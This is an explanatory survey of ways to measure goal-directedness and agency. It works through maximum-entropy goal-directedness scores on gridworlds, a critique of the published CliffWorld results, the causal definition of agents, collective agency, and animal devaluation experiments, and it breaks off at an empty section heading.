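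Two other papers reach similar conclusions about objectivity. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly any system with inputs and outputs can be described as pursuing a goal, and that which of these goals are meaningful depends on an arbitrary choice of reference frame. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also accepts that a system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways, but builds its mathematics on this premise rather than treating it as an objection.

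I agree that a goal-directedness score doesn't describe the mouse alone. But speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people measure it routinely, so this dependence doesn't show that goal-directedness can't be measured.

The comparison with speed is limited because speeds can be converted exactly between frames of reference, whereas MEG has only a few partial rules. For example, adding candidate goals never lowers the score, and MacDermott and colleagues prove an inequality for intermediate goals.

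Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and stick to suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues already list the choice of variables as a limitation and warn that MEG may be misleadingly low if a system pursues something nobody thought to measure.

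## Computing scores in finite environments

To compute MEG, an observer has to find the best predictor among infinitely many policies, one for each expected utility that the mouse could achieve. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in an MDP, each expected utility has exactly one most random policy, and that one formula with a single adjustable number, β, gives all of these policies. The observer therefore only has to search for the best β.

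### Working backwards from the last move

For a given β, the observer finds the policy by soft value iteration, which starts at the last move and works backwards. On the last move, the value of an action is just its expected utility. On every earlier move t, it is

Q_t(s, a) = expected value of [ U + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_{t+1}(s′, b)) ]

Here U is the utility collected at this step, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions b available in s′. The second term is the soft value of s′. The policy takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q_t(s, a)). These probabilities depend on the number of moves left, so they can differ between visits to the same square.

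Take the nine-square board again, with four moves and a utility of 1 if the mouse ends on the cheese. Write z for e^β, and give each square a weight equal to exp(β × soft value). With no moves left, the cheese has a weight of z and every other square a weight of 1. One move earlier, each square's weight is the sum of the weights of the four squares its moves lead to, so a square next to the cheese has z + 3. After four rounds of adding, the starting corner has 6z + 250, one term for each of the 256 possible sequences of moves. Going up from there leads to a square with a weight of 3z + 61, so

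P(up) = (3z + 61) / (6z + 250)

This is 25% when β = 0 and approaches 50% as β grows. The other two moves bump into a wall, and each has a probability of 64 / (6z + 250), which shrinks towards zero.

If a move can have several results, the formula averages over them after taking the logarithm. Suppose going left is always worth 1, and going right is worth 10 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise. Both have an expected utility of 1, so the policy is equally likely to choose either. Averaging before taking the logarithm would give the gamble a value of 7.7 at β = 1, and the observer would wrongly predict that the mouse almost always gambles, because the formula would treat the result of the gamble as partly under the mouse's control.

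### Searching for β

MacDermott and colleagues find the best β by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that improves the score. The slope of the score is simple:

slope = expected utility of the observed policy − expected utility of the Boltzmann policy

The observer raises β if the mouse does better than the model predicts and lowers it if the mouse does worse. Each step requires one backward pass to find the new policy.

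Suppose the mouse on the nine-square board gets the cheese half the time. The model's predicted probability of success is 6z / (6z + 250). At β = 0 this is 2.3%, so the slope is 0.5 − 0.023 = 0.477. With a step size of 1, β goes to 0.48, then 0.94, then 1.38, and reaches about 3.3 after ten steps. The slope is zero when 6z = 250, at β = 3.73. The score there is 1.20 nats, which matches the result from the shortcut formula for success rates.

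There is only one peak because a higher β always raises the Boltzmann policy's expected utility, unless every policy has the same expected utility. The slope therefore falls as β rises and can cross zero only once.

For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the slope never reaches zero, because a Boltzmann policy with a finite β sometimes fails. The best β is infinite, but the score is finite. In this example, about nine steps bring β to 5 and the score to 3.51. Bringing β to 10 takes more than 500 steps and raises the score to 3.752, just below the limit of 3.753. Stopping early therefore gives a score that is slightly too low, or much too low if the steps are small. For a mouse that does as badly as possible, the best β is minus infinity, and the same problem occurs.

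### Learning the utility function as well

If the goal is unknown, the second algorithm adjusts the utility function's parameters θ together with β. The slope with respect to θ has the same form, and equals how much a change in θ would raise the observed policy's expected utility minus how much it would raise the model's.

This is easiest to see if θ is a table with one utility value per square. The observer raises the utility of squares the mouse visits more often than the model predicts and lowers the utility of the others. The objective still has only one peak, because the total utility is a weighted sum of the table's entries.

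MacDermott and colleagues used a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units instead. A network can handle far more states than a table, but its utilities are not a weighted sum of its parameters, so the search can get stuck on a lower peak. Any utility function that it finds does belong to the allowed class, so its score can't exceed the true maximum. The result is a lower bound. (The published pseudocode also has a slip in the update for θ, which adds the step to β instead of to θ.)

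imitation's *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the software library that MacDermott and colleagues adapted, shows why the choice of function matters. The tutorial starts with an expert policy that earns about 325 on average in a small gridworld. A reward that was linear in the square's coordinates produced a policy that earned only 116. A network with 256 hidden units matched the expert's earnings and visited the squares almost equally often, but the reward it learned was quite different from the true one. It valued squares just below the goal almost as highly as the goal itself, because an upward wind would soon carry the agent there.

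### The CliffWorld tests

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in a version of the same gridworld, called CliffWorld. It has four rows of ten squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 0.3 probability of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 for each step on the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. The agent's best route is to go down, travel along a lower row and come up at the end.

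One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal to 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares along both the top row and the right-hand column, and scored an optimal policy for each version. The other scored epsilon-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The known-utility score uses the environment's own reward, and the unknown-utility score uses the network. Because the network starts from random values, its scores are averages over several runs. All scores are in nats.

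| Policy | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| Optimal, goal length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| Optimal, goal length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| Optimal, goal length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| ε = 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

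MacDermott and colleagues interpret the first experiment as showing that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies succeed. The first extension halves the score because of the board's layout. When the goal is a single corner square, two of the four moves keep the agent there because it bumps into a wall. After the first extension, all four moves from the corner leave the agent on a goal square, so its choice there no longer provides evidence of a goal.

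The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy goes to the nearest part of the goal and stays there. A narrower utility function that rewards only that part predicts this behaviour better than the environment's reward does. The policy for the longest goal is therefore about as predictable as the others, even though its known-utility score is half that of the policy for a single-square goal.

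### Three results that need explaining

The known-utility score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at the last step, so the summary that it falls as the task gets easier is wrong there. Random variation can't explain the rise, because the calculation is deterministic.

Making a goal easier can raise the score. On the nine-square board with four moves, suppose the mouse earns 1 for each step it spends on a goal square. If only the top right corner counts, 6 of the 256 sequences are optimal and a perfect mouse scores 3.75. If the bottom right corner counts too, the mouse does best by going right twice and staying there. Only 4 sequences are optimal, because there is one shortest route to that corner, and the score rises to 4.16.

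It is less clear that this happened in CliffWorld. The longer goal region contains the shorter one, so any way of staying inside the shorter region also works in the longer one, and the agent can get there at least as quickly. Lengthening the region should therefore give an optimal agent more freedom and lower the score. The search may instead have stopped too early. The best β for an optimal policy is infinite, so every known-utility score in this experiment may be too low, possibly by more for length 3 than for length 4.

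With a single goal square, the unknown-utility score is 34.3, lower than the known-utility score of 37.8. The maximum over many utility functions can't be lower than the score of any one of them, and a network of this size should be able to represent the true reward on 40 squares. The search probably got stuck, which would also explain why the results varied most in this case. Each run gives a lower bound, so the best run is more informative than the average. The observer can also start the network from the known reward, which would guarantee a score of at least 37.8.

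The most puzzling result is that the known-utility score falls from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one that errs 10% of the time. An obvious possible explanation is that the Boltzmann model heavily penalizes errors that lose a lot of utility, and a step onto the cliff loses far more than a step in a slightly wrong direction. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss this, but a rough calculation by hand can check it.

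The first step is to work out how long the runs were. Each decision adds at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 decisions. On the goal square, each decision adds only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because two moves are equally good. If the agent takes 14 steps to reach the goal and stays there for 26, an optimal policy scores 14 × 1.39 + 26 × 0.69, or about 37.4. That 40-step total is close to the published score, and the runs in imitation's tutorial are also 40 steps long.

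Now suppose the agent is on the goal square and errs 10% of the time, half the time by going left and half by going down. Going left puts it on the cliff, which costs 20. Going down costs 11, but the wind cancels the move 30% of the time, so the average cost is 7.7. The score per decision is:

| On the goal square | Nats per decision |
|---|---|
| No errors | 0.69 |
| 10% errors, all equally costly | 0.37 |
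| 10% errors, with the real costs | 0.32 |

Most of the loss comes from making errors at all. How bad the errors are adds little to it, because the best-fitting β falls to about 0.15, and at that value the model predicts some serious errors. Over 26 steps, the agent would score about 8 nats on the goal square alone. A rough estimate for the whole run, with one β throughout, is at least 10 nats.

The Boltzmann penalty probably explains only part of the fall. If every error lost the same amount of reward, an agent with ε = 0.1 would score about 23 nats over the whole run, not far from the unknown-utility score of 26.1. The network can learn utilities under which the agent's errors lose little, while the environment's reward is fixed. Unequal losses might reduce the score from 23 to somewhere above 10, but something else is needed to explain 2.4. The search for β may have stopped too soon, or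 the two experiments may have used different settings. Rerunning the published code with a longer search would show which explanation is right.

In the last rows of the table, the known-utility score reaches its minimum near ε = 0.8 and then rises slightly, which suggests that errors in this set-up never include the best action, as in the version that Orseau and colleagues use. The score is zero when a policy earns exactly what random choice would, and because it is unsigned, it rises again for policies that do worse. If one action out of four is best, a policy in this version is completely random at ε = 0.75 and chooses the best action less often than chance at ε = 0.9. In the more common version, where errors can include the best action, a policy with ε = 0.9 would still do better than random.

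### How much each measure costs to compute

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. With 40 squares, four actions and 40 time steps, one backward pass calculates 6,400 action values, and each step of the search needs one pass. The amount of computation grows with the number of states, which is manageable on a grid but not when each state is a camera image. They warn that the calculation may become intractable in such settings.

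The agent-or-device comparison also needs an exact solution of the environment for each goal. After that, the amount of computation is proportional to the number of ε values times the number of goals times the number of steps. With 50 values of ε, four goals and runs of up to 100 steps, this is at most 20,000 small updates per run. Without goal switching, the integral over ε removes the factor of 50 and leaves 400. Solving the environment usually takes most of the computation, so a thousand goals take about a thousand times as much computation as one.

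An exact coherence ratio is much harder to compute. A world with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, which is about 10²⁴ for CliffWorld and 10³⁸⁹ for the taxi game. Sampling rewards until one makes a given policy optimal is infeasible at this size. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* also notes that if a policy is indifferent between two paths, a tiny change in the reward on one of them rules out more than half of the optimal policies. MEG avoids both problems because its policies differ only in β and because almost optimal policies get almost the same score as optimal ones.

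| Method | What the observer has to compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, known utility | One backward pass for each step of the search | 6,400 action values per pass |
| MEG, unknown utility | The same, plus updates to the network | 6,400 per pass, with no guarantee of the best result |
| Agent or device | One solution per goal, then ε values × goals × steps | 20,000 updates for 100 steps |
| Exact coherence ratio | Probabilities over all deterministic policies | About 10²⁴ policies in CliffWorld |
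| Causal discovery | The system's behaviour after each combination of changes | 1,024 combinations for ten features with two settings each |
| Universal priors | A sum over all programs | Not computable |

Causal discovery identifies agents by changing what their actions do, and the number of experiments this requires can matter more than the amount of computation. Each additional feature with two settings doubles the number of combinations, and the observer may have to let the system relearn after every change. Changing one feature at a time takes far fewer experiments but can miss adaptations that appear only when two features change together. MacDermott and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical.

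A universal prior cannot be computed, even with unlimited computing power, because no procedure can decide which programs will eventually print the observed behaviour. The speed prior is computable, but calculating it can still be slow.

### What survives sampling and approximation

In larger environments, an observer has to estimate some of these quantities from samples. This works fairly well for MEG with a known utility, because the score depends on the observed behaviour only through its expected utility, and a small error in that estimate changes the score by about β times as much. Suppose the mouse on the nine-square board reaches the cheese in 50 of 100 runs. The standard error of its success rate is 0.05 and β is 3.73, so the estimated score is 1.20, with a standard error of 0.19. If the mouse succeeds in all 100 runs, the estimate is 3.75. A mouse with a true success rate of 98%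 has a score of 3.58, but it would also succeed in all 100 runs 13% of the time.

The observer also has to know what other policies would earn, so recordings of the mouse alone are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues note that this requires being able to run different policies in the environment, but not a written-out causal model.

Unknown-utility scores lose more accuracy when they are computed from sampled runs. In the imitation library's tutorial, a network trained on exact visit frequencies came within 0.05 expected visits of the expert on every square. A network trained on ten sampled runs still had a gap of 0.51 from its data, and its weights were still growing when training stopped. Its policy earned as much reward as the expert's, but MEG measures how well the model predicts actions, and a flexible utility function can fit accidental patterns in ten runs.

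If the observer also estimates the soft values by sampling, MacDermott and colleagues claim only an "approximate lower bound". The estimated policy may no longer be one of the most random policies for any goal, so it could predict the mouse's habits as well as its goal-directed behaviour and give a score above the true maximum. Fitting the model on some runs and scoring it on others guards against accidental patterns but not against stable habits.

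More recent studies of language models do not use soft values. Arghal and colleagues estimated each model's policy by counting how often it chose each action on each square, and compared it with the optimal policy. They reported the share of moves that were optimal and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Both the divergence and the randomness of the models' choices rose with grid size and the number of obstacles. Distance from the target mattered mainly on the larger grids.

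These counts preserve the ranking of easy and hard grids, but they can make a policy look less random than it is. If a model chooses uniformly among four actions and visits a square once, the estimated policy for that square has zero entropy. After ten visits, the estimated entropy is still about 0.15 nats below the true value of 1.39 on average. Comparisons between squares with very different numbers of visits can therefore be misleading unless the observer corrects for this bias.

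The hard part of Everitt and colleagues' approach is computing the best return that a system could achieve with its actual capabilities. Underestimating those capabilities can produce a score above 1, which Everitt and colleagues say would indicate a misjudgment of capabilities. For example, if the estimate implies that a mouse could earn at most 0.5, random movement earns 0.204 and the mouse actually earns 0.6, its score is (0.6 − 0.204)/(0.5 − 0.204), or 1.34. An overestimate is harder to detect because it only makes the mouse look less goal-directed.

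Coherence ratios are the most vulnerable to approximation error. To sample policies for a large environment, the observer needs a learning algorithm that finds good policies for random rewards, and *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* warns that the algorithm may favour some good policies over others. The ratio would then partly measure which policies the algorithm tends to find. A classifier adds further approximation because its output depends on which features of a policy it receives, and Xu and Rivera chose those by hand. In an environment with a few states, the observer can calculate the exact ratio and check the classifier against it before using the classifier elsewhere.

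## Finding agents by changing what their actions do

The scores so far describe how a system behaves while the rules of its environment stay the same, so the rock that blocks a pipe can score well by luck. Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

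The definition also works for a system that makes a single choice between two options, since even the simplest policy can change.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example has three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle that can go left or right. The floor is icy. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and it is worth 1. A mouse that chooses right can therefore expect

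0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and a mouse that chooses left can expect 0.30. Changing the ice or the cheese changes these payoffs:

| p | q | Right pays | Left pays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The expected reward for going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) higher than for going left. The best choice therefore switches when either p or q crosses 0.5, and switches back when both do. Smaller changes don't affect which choice is best. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the expected reward is still 0.55 for right and 0.45 for left, so even a perfectly rational mouse keeps going right, and an experimenter who tried only this change would learn nothing about whether the mouse is an agent.

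The mouse also needs a way to find out what has changed. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the ice repeatedly under the new setting until its behaviour settles. If the experimenter then interferes with a single run, for example by carrying the mouse to the left square, the mouse has no chance to adapt. A mouse with a very poor memory might never learn that the cheese has moved, and the experiment would wrongly class it with the rock.

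### Links between mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues describe these experiments with a mechanised causal model, which has two layers. The object-level layer contains the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The second layer contains a mechanism variable for each of these. The mouse's policy governs its choice, p governs how its position depends on the choice, and q governs how getting the cheese depends on its position. Causal models usually treat mechanisms as independent, so changing one doesn't change the others. Agents are an exception, because a change in p or q can also change the policy.

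To find the links, the experimenter takes each pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other responds. If it responds under any setting of the rest, they draw an arrow from the first to the second. In the ice example, the arrows run from choice to position, from position to cheese, from each mechanism to its own variable, and from p and q to the policy. No arrow runs from the policy to p, since the ice is equally slippery whatever the mouse usually does. If the mouse always went right, there would be no arrows between mechanisms, and the model would contain no agent.

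Both p and q affect the policy, but the mouse wants the cheese and has no interest in either square for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues capture this difference with "terminal" links. Take a link from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V. The link is terminal if it passes two tests:

- V's mechanism still responds after the experimenter stops W from affecting anything further along.
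- V's mechanism stops responding after the experimenter stops V from affecting anything further along.

The link from q to the policy passes both tests. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut in the first test. For the second test, suppose a conveyor belt carries the mouse to a random side whatever it chooses. Once the mouse knows this, it has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves.

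The link from p fails the first test. If a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, because its position matters only as a way of getting the cheese.

The conveyor belt excludes responses that serve no purpose. Suppose a mouse walks towards the stronger smell of cheese by reflex. Its choices change with q, and would still do so on the conveyor belt, where walking gets it nowhere. The link isn't terminal, so the mouse's choice doesn't count as a decision.

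We can then identify the agents from the terminal links. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal link, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal links belong to the same agent. In the ice example, this gives one agent, which chooses a direction to get the cheese.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds exactly the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

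1. Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and separate agents don't share a utility.
2. Every agent chooses the best policy available after any change the experimenter makes, taking the other agents' policies into account.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it never changes its policy without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal links.
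5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents can respond to this.

The proof shows why the assumptions are so strong. To reveal a decision, the experimenter makes the utility match it exactly. On the ice, this means setting p = 1 and q = 1, so that going right always gives a utility of 1 and going left gives 0. The experimenter then reverses the rule by setting q = 0. An agent that always chooses the best policy has to switch, which reveals the link. If its choice no longer has any effect, all policies are equally good and it has no reason to switch, so the link is terminal.

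Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. It fails in an assistance game, where a robot helps a human and must infer the human's preferences from their actions. The robot and the human have the same utility, so the procedure treats them as one agent. The procedure can also miss an agent. For example, a reputation for retaliating may keep rivals away even though no single act of retaliation brings any benefit. The agent's policy affects its utility through other agents' policies, but its individual choices don't, so the procedure classifies those choices as chance events.

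Real learners also violate the assumptions about perfect choice and ties, though imperfect choice often does little harm. A mouse that takes the better side 80% of the time will go right on 80% of runs when q = 0.9 and left on 80% when q = 0.1, so the effect of q on its choice is easy to see. Kenton and colleagues note that their procedure can find decisions under weaker conditions, though with some false positives. It mainly requires that the change alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to the change.

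Ties between actions cause more trouble. Suppose a mouse wants cheese and goes right by habit, but explores more when cheese is scarce. On a conveyor belt that usually carries it to the right whatever it chooses, its choice has no effect, but it still changes its policy when lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 makes cheese scarce. The link from q then fails the second test, so the procedure doesn't count the mouse as an agent. Finite data cause a similar problem. The procedure compares exact distributions, but two measured policies will nearly always differ slightly, so users need a rule for how large a difference counts as a response.

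The last assumption is realistic in a gridworld, where the experimenter can rewrite the simulator, but much less so elsewhere. For example, few experimenters can make an animal's food depend on its movements in every possible way.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

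They likewise conclude that the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, they generally don't count the policy alone as an agent.

This fits badly with the examples that Orseau and colleagues took from Dennett, in which a thermostat was a borderline agent and AlphaGo's policy network was a clear one. Both fail this test on their own, but pass when the system being tested includes the process that made them. A frozen policy that takes a mouse to the cheese from every square also fails if it can't adjust when someone swaps "up" and "down", although an optimal policy gets a high MEG score on the original board.

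Kenton and colleagues defend the verdict by arguing that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. In the comments on their forum post about the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that human reflexes would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so they reflect a decision by evolution. He distinguished this inherited agency from the agency of "proper agents" such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

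The conveyor-belt test addresses the worry that almost anything will qualify as an agent if we include enough of its history. Suppose a stream carries stones into a pipe until one gets stuck. In a wider pipe, a larger stone would get stuck, so the stone and the stream together seem to adapt. The test excludes them because stones of the right size would still get stuck if someone dug a bypass that let the water flow around any blockage. A plumber's plug may be identical to the stone, but it comes from a process that responds to what plugs do. With the bypass in place, the plumber would stop fitting plugs to the pipe, because they would no longer stop the water.

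A frozen policy can also qualify as an agent on its own. Suppose a sign beside the ice shows the current rules, and a mouse has trained on thousands of versions of the game. Its frozen policy may go left or right depending on the sign, and ignore the cheese's position when the sign shows that a conveyor belt is running. A planning program that receives the rules as input can do the same without changing its code. A policy fails if it cannot detect a change in the rules or cannot use that information.

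The verdict is reasonable if the aim is to find out where a goal came from. It is less useful for predicting what a trained system will do, because a policy that reliably reaches the cheese is just as effective after training stops. It also can't distinguish between good and bad policies produced by the same training process. If one training run produces a mouse that finds the cheese and another produces a mouse that gets stuck in a corner, an observer has to test the two policies directly to learn which one pursues the cheese.

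### Objections from the authors of MEG

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both the causal definition and MEG. In the later paper, MacDermott and colleagues give several reasons to prefer MEG.

**There is no definition of a mechanism variable.** MacDermott and colleagues model a mouse that goes left or right for cheese both with and without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the model that has them. The mouse that reads a sign raises the same problem. If the model includes the sign as an object-level variable, the mouse has one fixed policy, "follow the sign", but if the model leaves the sign out, the policy appears to change whenever the rules do.

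Everitt replied to a similar objection from Carey that repetition naturally separates object-level variables from mechanisms. When a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines, the choice and the payout are new in each round, so they are object-level variables. The gambler's policy and the machines' odds carry over from one round to the next, so they are mechanisms. The odds affect the first payout, which affects the policy in the second round. If we leave the first round's choice and payout out of the model, the odds link directly to the policy.

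Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, developed this idea into a general method. It starts with a model of how a system learns step by step and derives a model of the system after learning has settled. A policy that never settles can't be a mechanism in the final model. Ånestrand acknowledges that the division is not always clear. If one of two learners settles while the other keeps changing, the second is better treated as part of the environment, so the same starting point can lead to different numbers of agents. In most gridworld experiments this isn't a serious problem, because the experimenter wrote the code and knows what carries over between runs.

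The procedure can only identify a utility among the variables already in the model, whereas MEG adds the utility as a hypothesis. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this limit with a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the blueprint is missing, the thermometer becomes the decision. If correctness is missing, the thermometer becomes the utility. All three descriptions are sensible, since someone did choose a blueprint to get a thermometer that works. Whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility therefore depends on which other variables are in the model.

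**This test gives only a yes or no answer.** In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many different changes. A person who feels cold puts on a coat within minutes, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. The researchers compare a system's performance with what it could have achieved. If q falls to 0.1 on the ice, a mouse that switches completely earns 0.70, which is the best possible. One that goes left 80% of the time earns 0.62, or 0.08 less, and one that keeps going right earns 0.30, or 0.40 less.

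The definition has no practical implementation, so researchers don't have a tool they can use. Everitt responded in the forum comments that the work's main value is conceptual and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't meet the practical need.

MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in MEG. It measures how well a goal predicts behaviour under one set of conditions, and the score may not hold under others. They suggest applying MEG to behaviour after interventions but leave this to future work. On the ice, the calculation is simple. Suppose the observer uses equal numbers of runs with q = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and fits a single β to all of them:

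| Mouse | MEG at q = 0.9 only | MEG over both settings |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0.69 | 0 |
| Takes the better side 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always takes the better side | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes right gets the cheese half the time across both settings, the same as chance, so its score falls to zero. This combination gives a graded answer and needs no terminal links. But the mouse that follows its nose by reflex would also score 0.69. A conveyor belt wouldn't reveal the reflex, because every policy scores 0 when the choice doesn't affect the cheese.

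### Groups that act as one agent

Actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning method, has two parts. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies both parts as agents. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. If the experimenter changes what actions lead to, the critic revises its predictions, but the actor doesn't respond when the critic's predictions are held fixed. The whole system learns to get reward even though neither part has reward as its utility.

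Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser model, which treats the actor and critic as one reward-maximising agent, would also be accurate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, proved for a single-step version that this model is a valid abstraction of the more detailed one. This means that an experimenter can translate interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one and always get matching results.

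Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as anything whose policy is always a best response under some utility function. They point out that a constant utility then makes every variable an agent. To exclude these cases, they call an agent "non-trivial" only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock but not the stones in the stream, because the size of the stuck stone changes with the pipe, and every such change is a best response under a constant utility. The conveyor-belt test of Kenton and colleagues is still needed to exclude the stones.

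They also prove that parts that never adapt can't combine into a non-trivial agent, as long as the simple model doesn't merge situations that the parts treat differently. Without this condition, a fixed policy can seem to adapt. For example, suppose a policy goes right in sunshine and left in fog, but the simple model leaves out the weather. If the share of sunny days falls from 90% to 10%, the system will go right less often, even though the policy hasn't changed.

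Real groups may behave like a single agent only approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffered from the world total. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and trained a model that treated each country as one agent to predict the new pollution levels. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that assumed no change:

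| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method chooses the level that maximizes the total utility of a country's citizens. The sum of their utility functions has the same form as the utility function the researchers gave each country, so a good fit is expected. The median vote's success is more informative because that method doesn't add up utilities.

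A random dictator is a citizen chosen at random who decides for the whole country. The result depends on who is chosen, even if nobody's preferences change. This probably explains much of the large error in both columns. Comparing the model's predictions with the average over many draws would separate this randomness from a real failure to behave like one agent.

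## Competence across changed environments

Causal tests change what a system's actions do and then give it time to relearn. A simpler test changes the task but keeps the effects of actions the same. A mouse that is trying to reach the cheese should still reach it if an experimenter starts it from another square, blocks its usual route or moves the cheese. The mouse can do this without changing its policy, so a frozen policy can pass this test even if it fails the causal one.

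### Persistence and plasticity

The idea is older than AI research. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite argued in 1947 that purposeful behaviour is plastic, meaning that it leads to the same result from many starting conditions. Ernest Nagel, writing in 1977, paired plasticity with persistence, where the system corrects its course when something pushes it off. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) combines the two, defining a system as having a goal if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it. Its example is a rat that gets to the food at the centre of a maze from any entrance and finds another way round if someone blocks a passage.

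This definition seems to let in too much. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever you release it, and rolls back if you nudge it. Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that Nagel added a requirement to exclude processes that follow from physical law. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests several versions of this requirement on pendulums. If at least two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep blood at about 90% water, a standard example of a goal-directed system. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work.

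Kodaj's simpler reply is that if we add barriers inside the bowl, so that it resembles a maze, the marble will get stuck on its way down, while a rat would go around them. This may not satisfy every philosopher, but it is useful for measurement because it replaces an argument about whether marbles are too simple to have goals with an experiment. The result still depends on which disturbances the experimenter thinks to try.

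### Devaluing the reward

Moving the food tests whether an animal's behaviour depends on where the food is. Psychologists also test whether it depends on how much the animal wants the food, a method called outcome devaluation. In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave each rat an aversion to one kind by injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it ate that kind. Finally, they gave the rats the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats with an aversion to the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats with an aversion to the other kind.

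The design rules out two simpler explanations. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they knew about the pellets. Adams reported the following year that the effect of devaluation depends on how much training the rats have had. It reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but made no difference after 500, which suggests that pressing had become a habit.

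A second method, contingency degradation, breaks the link between action and outcome. The experimenter delivers food just as often whether or not the animal presses the lever, so an animal that presses to get food has no reason to keep pressing. The conveyor belt in the causal tests also breaks this link.

A gridworld policy can reach a goal that has been moved and still fail both of these tests. A policy that takes the mouse to the cheese from every square will keep doing so after the cheese has gone bad, unless the policy receives the cheese's value as an input or the mouse can keep learning.

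### One board, two policies

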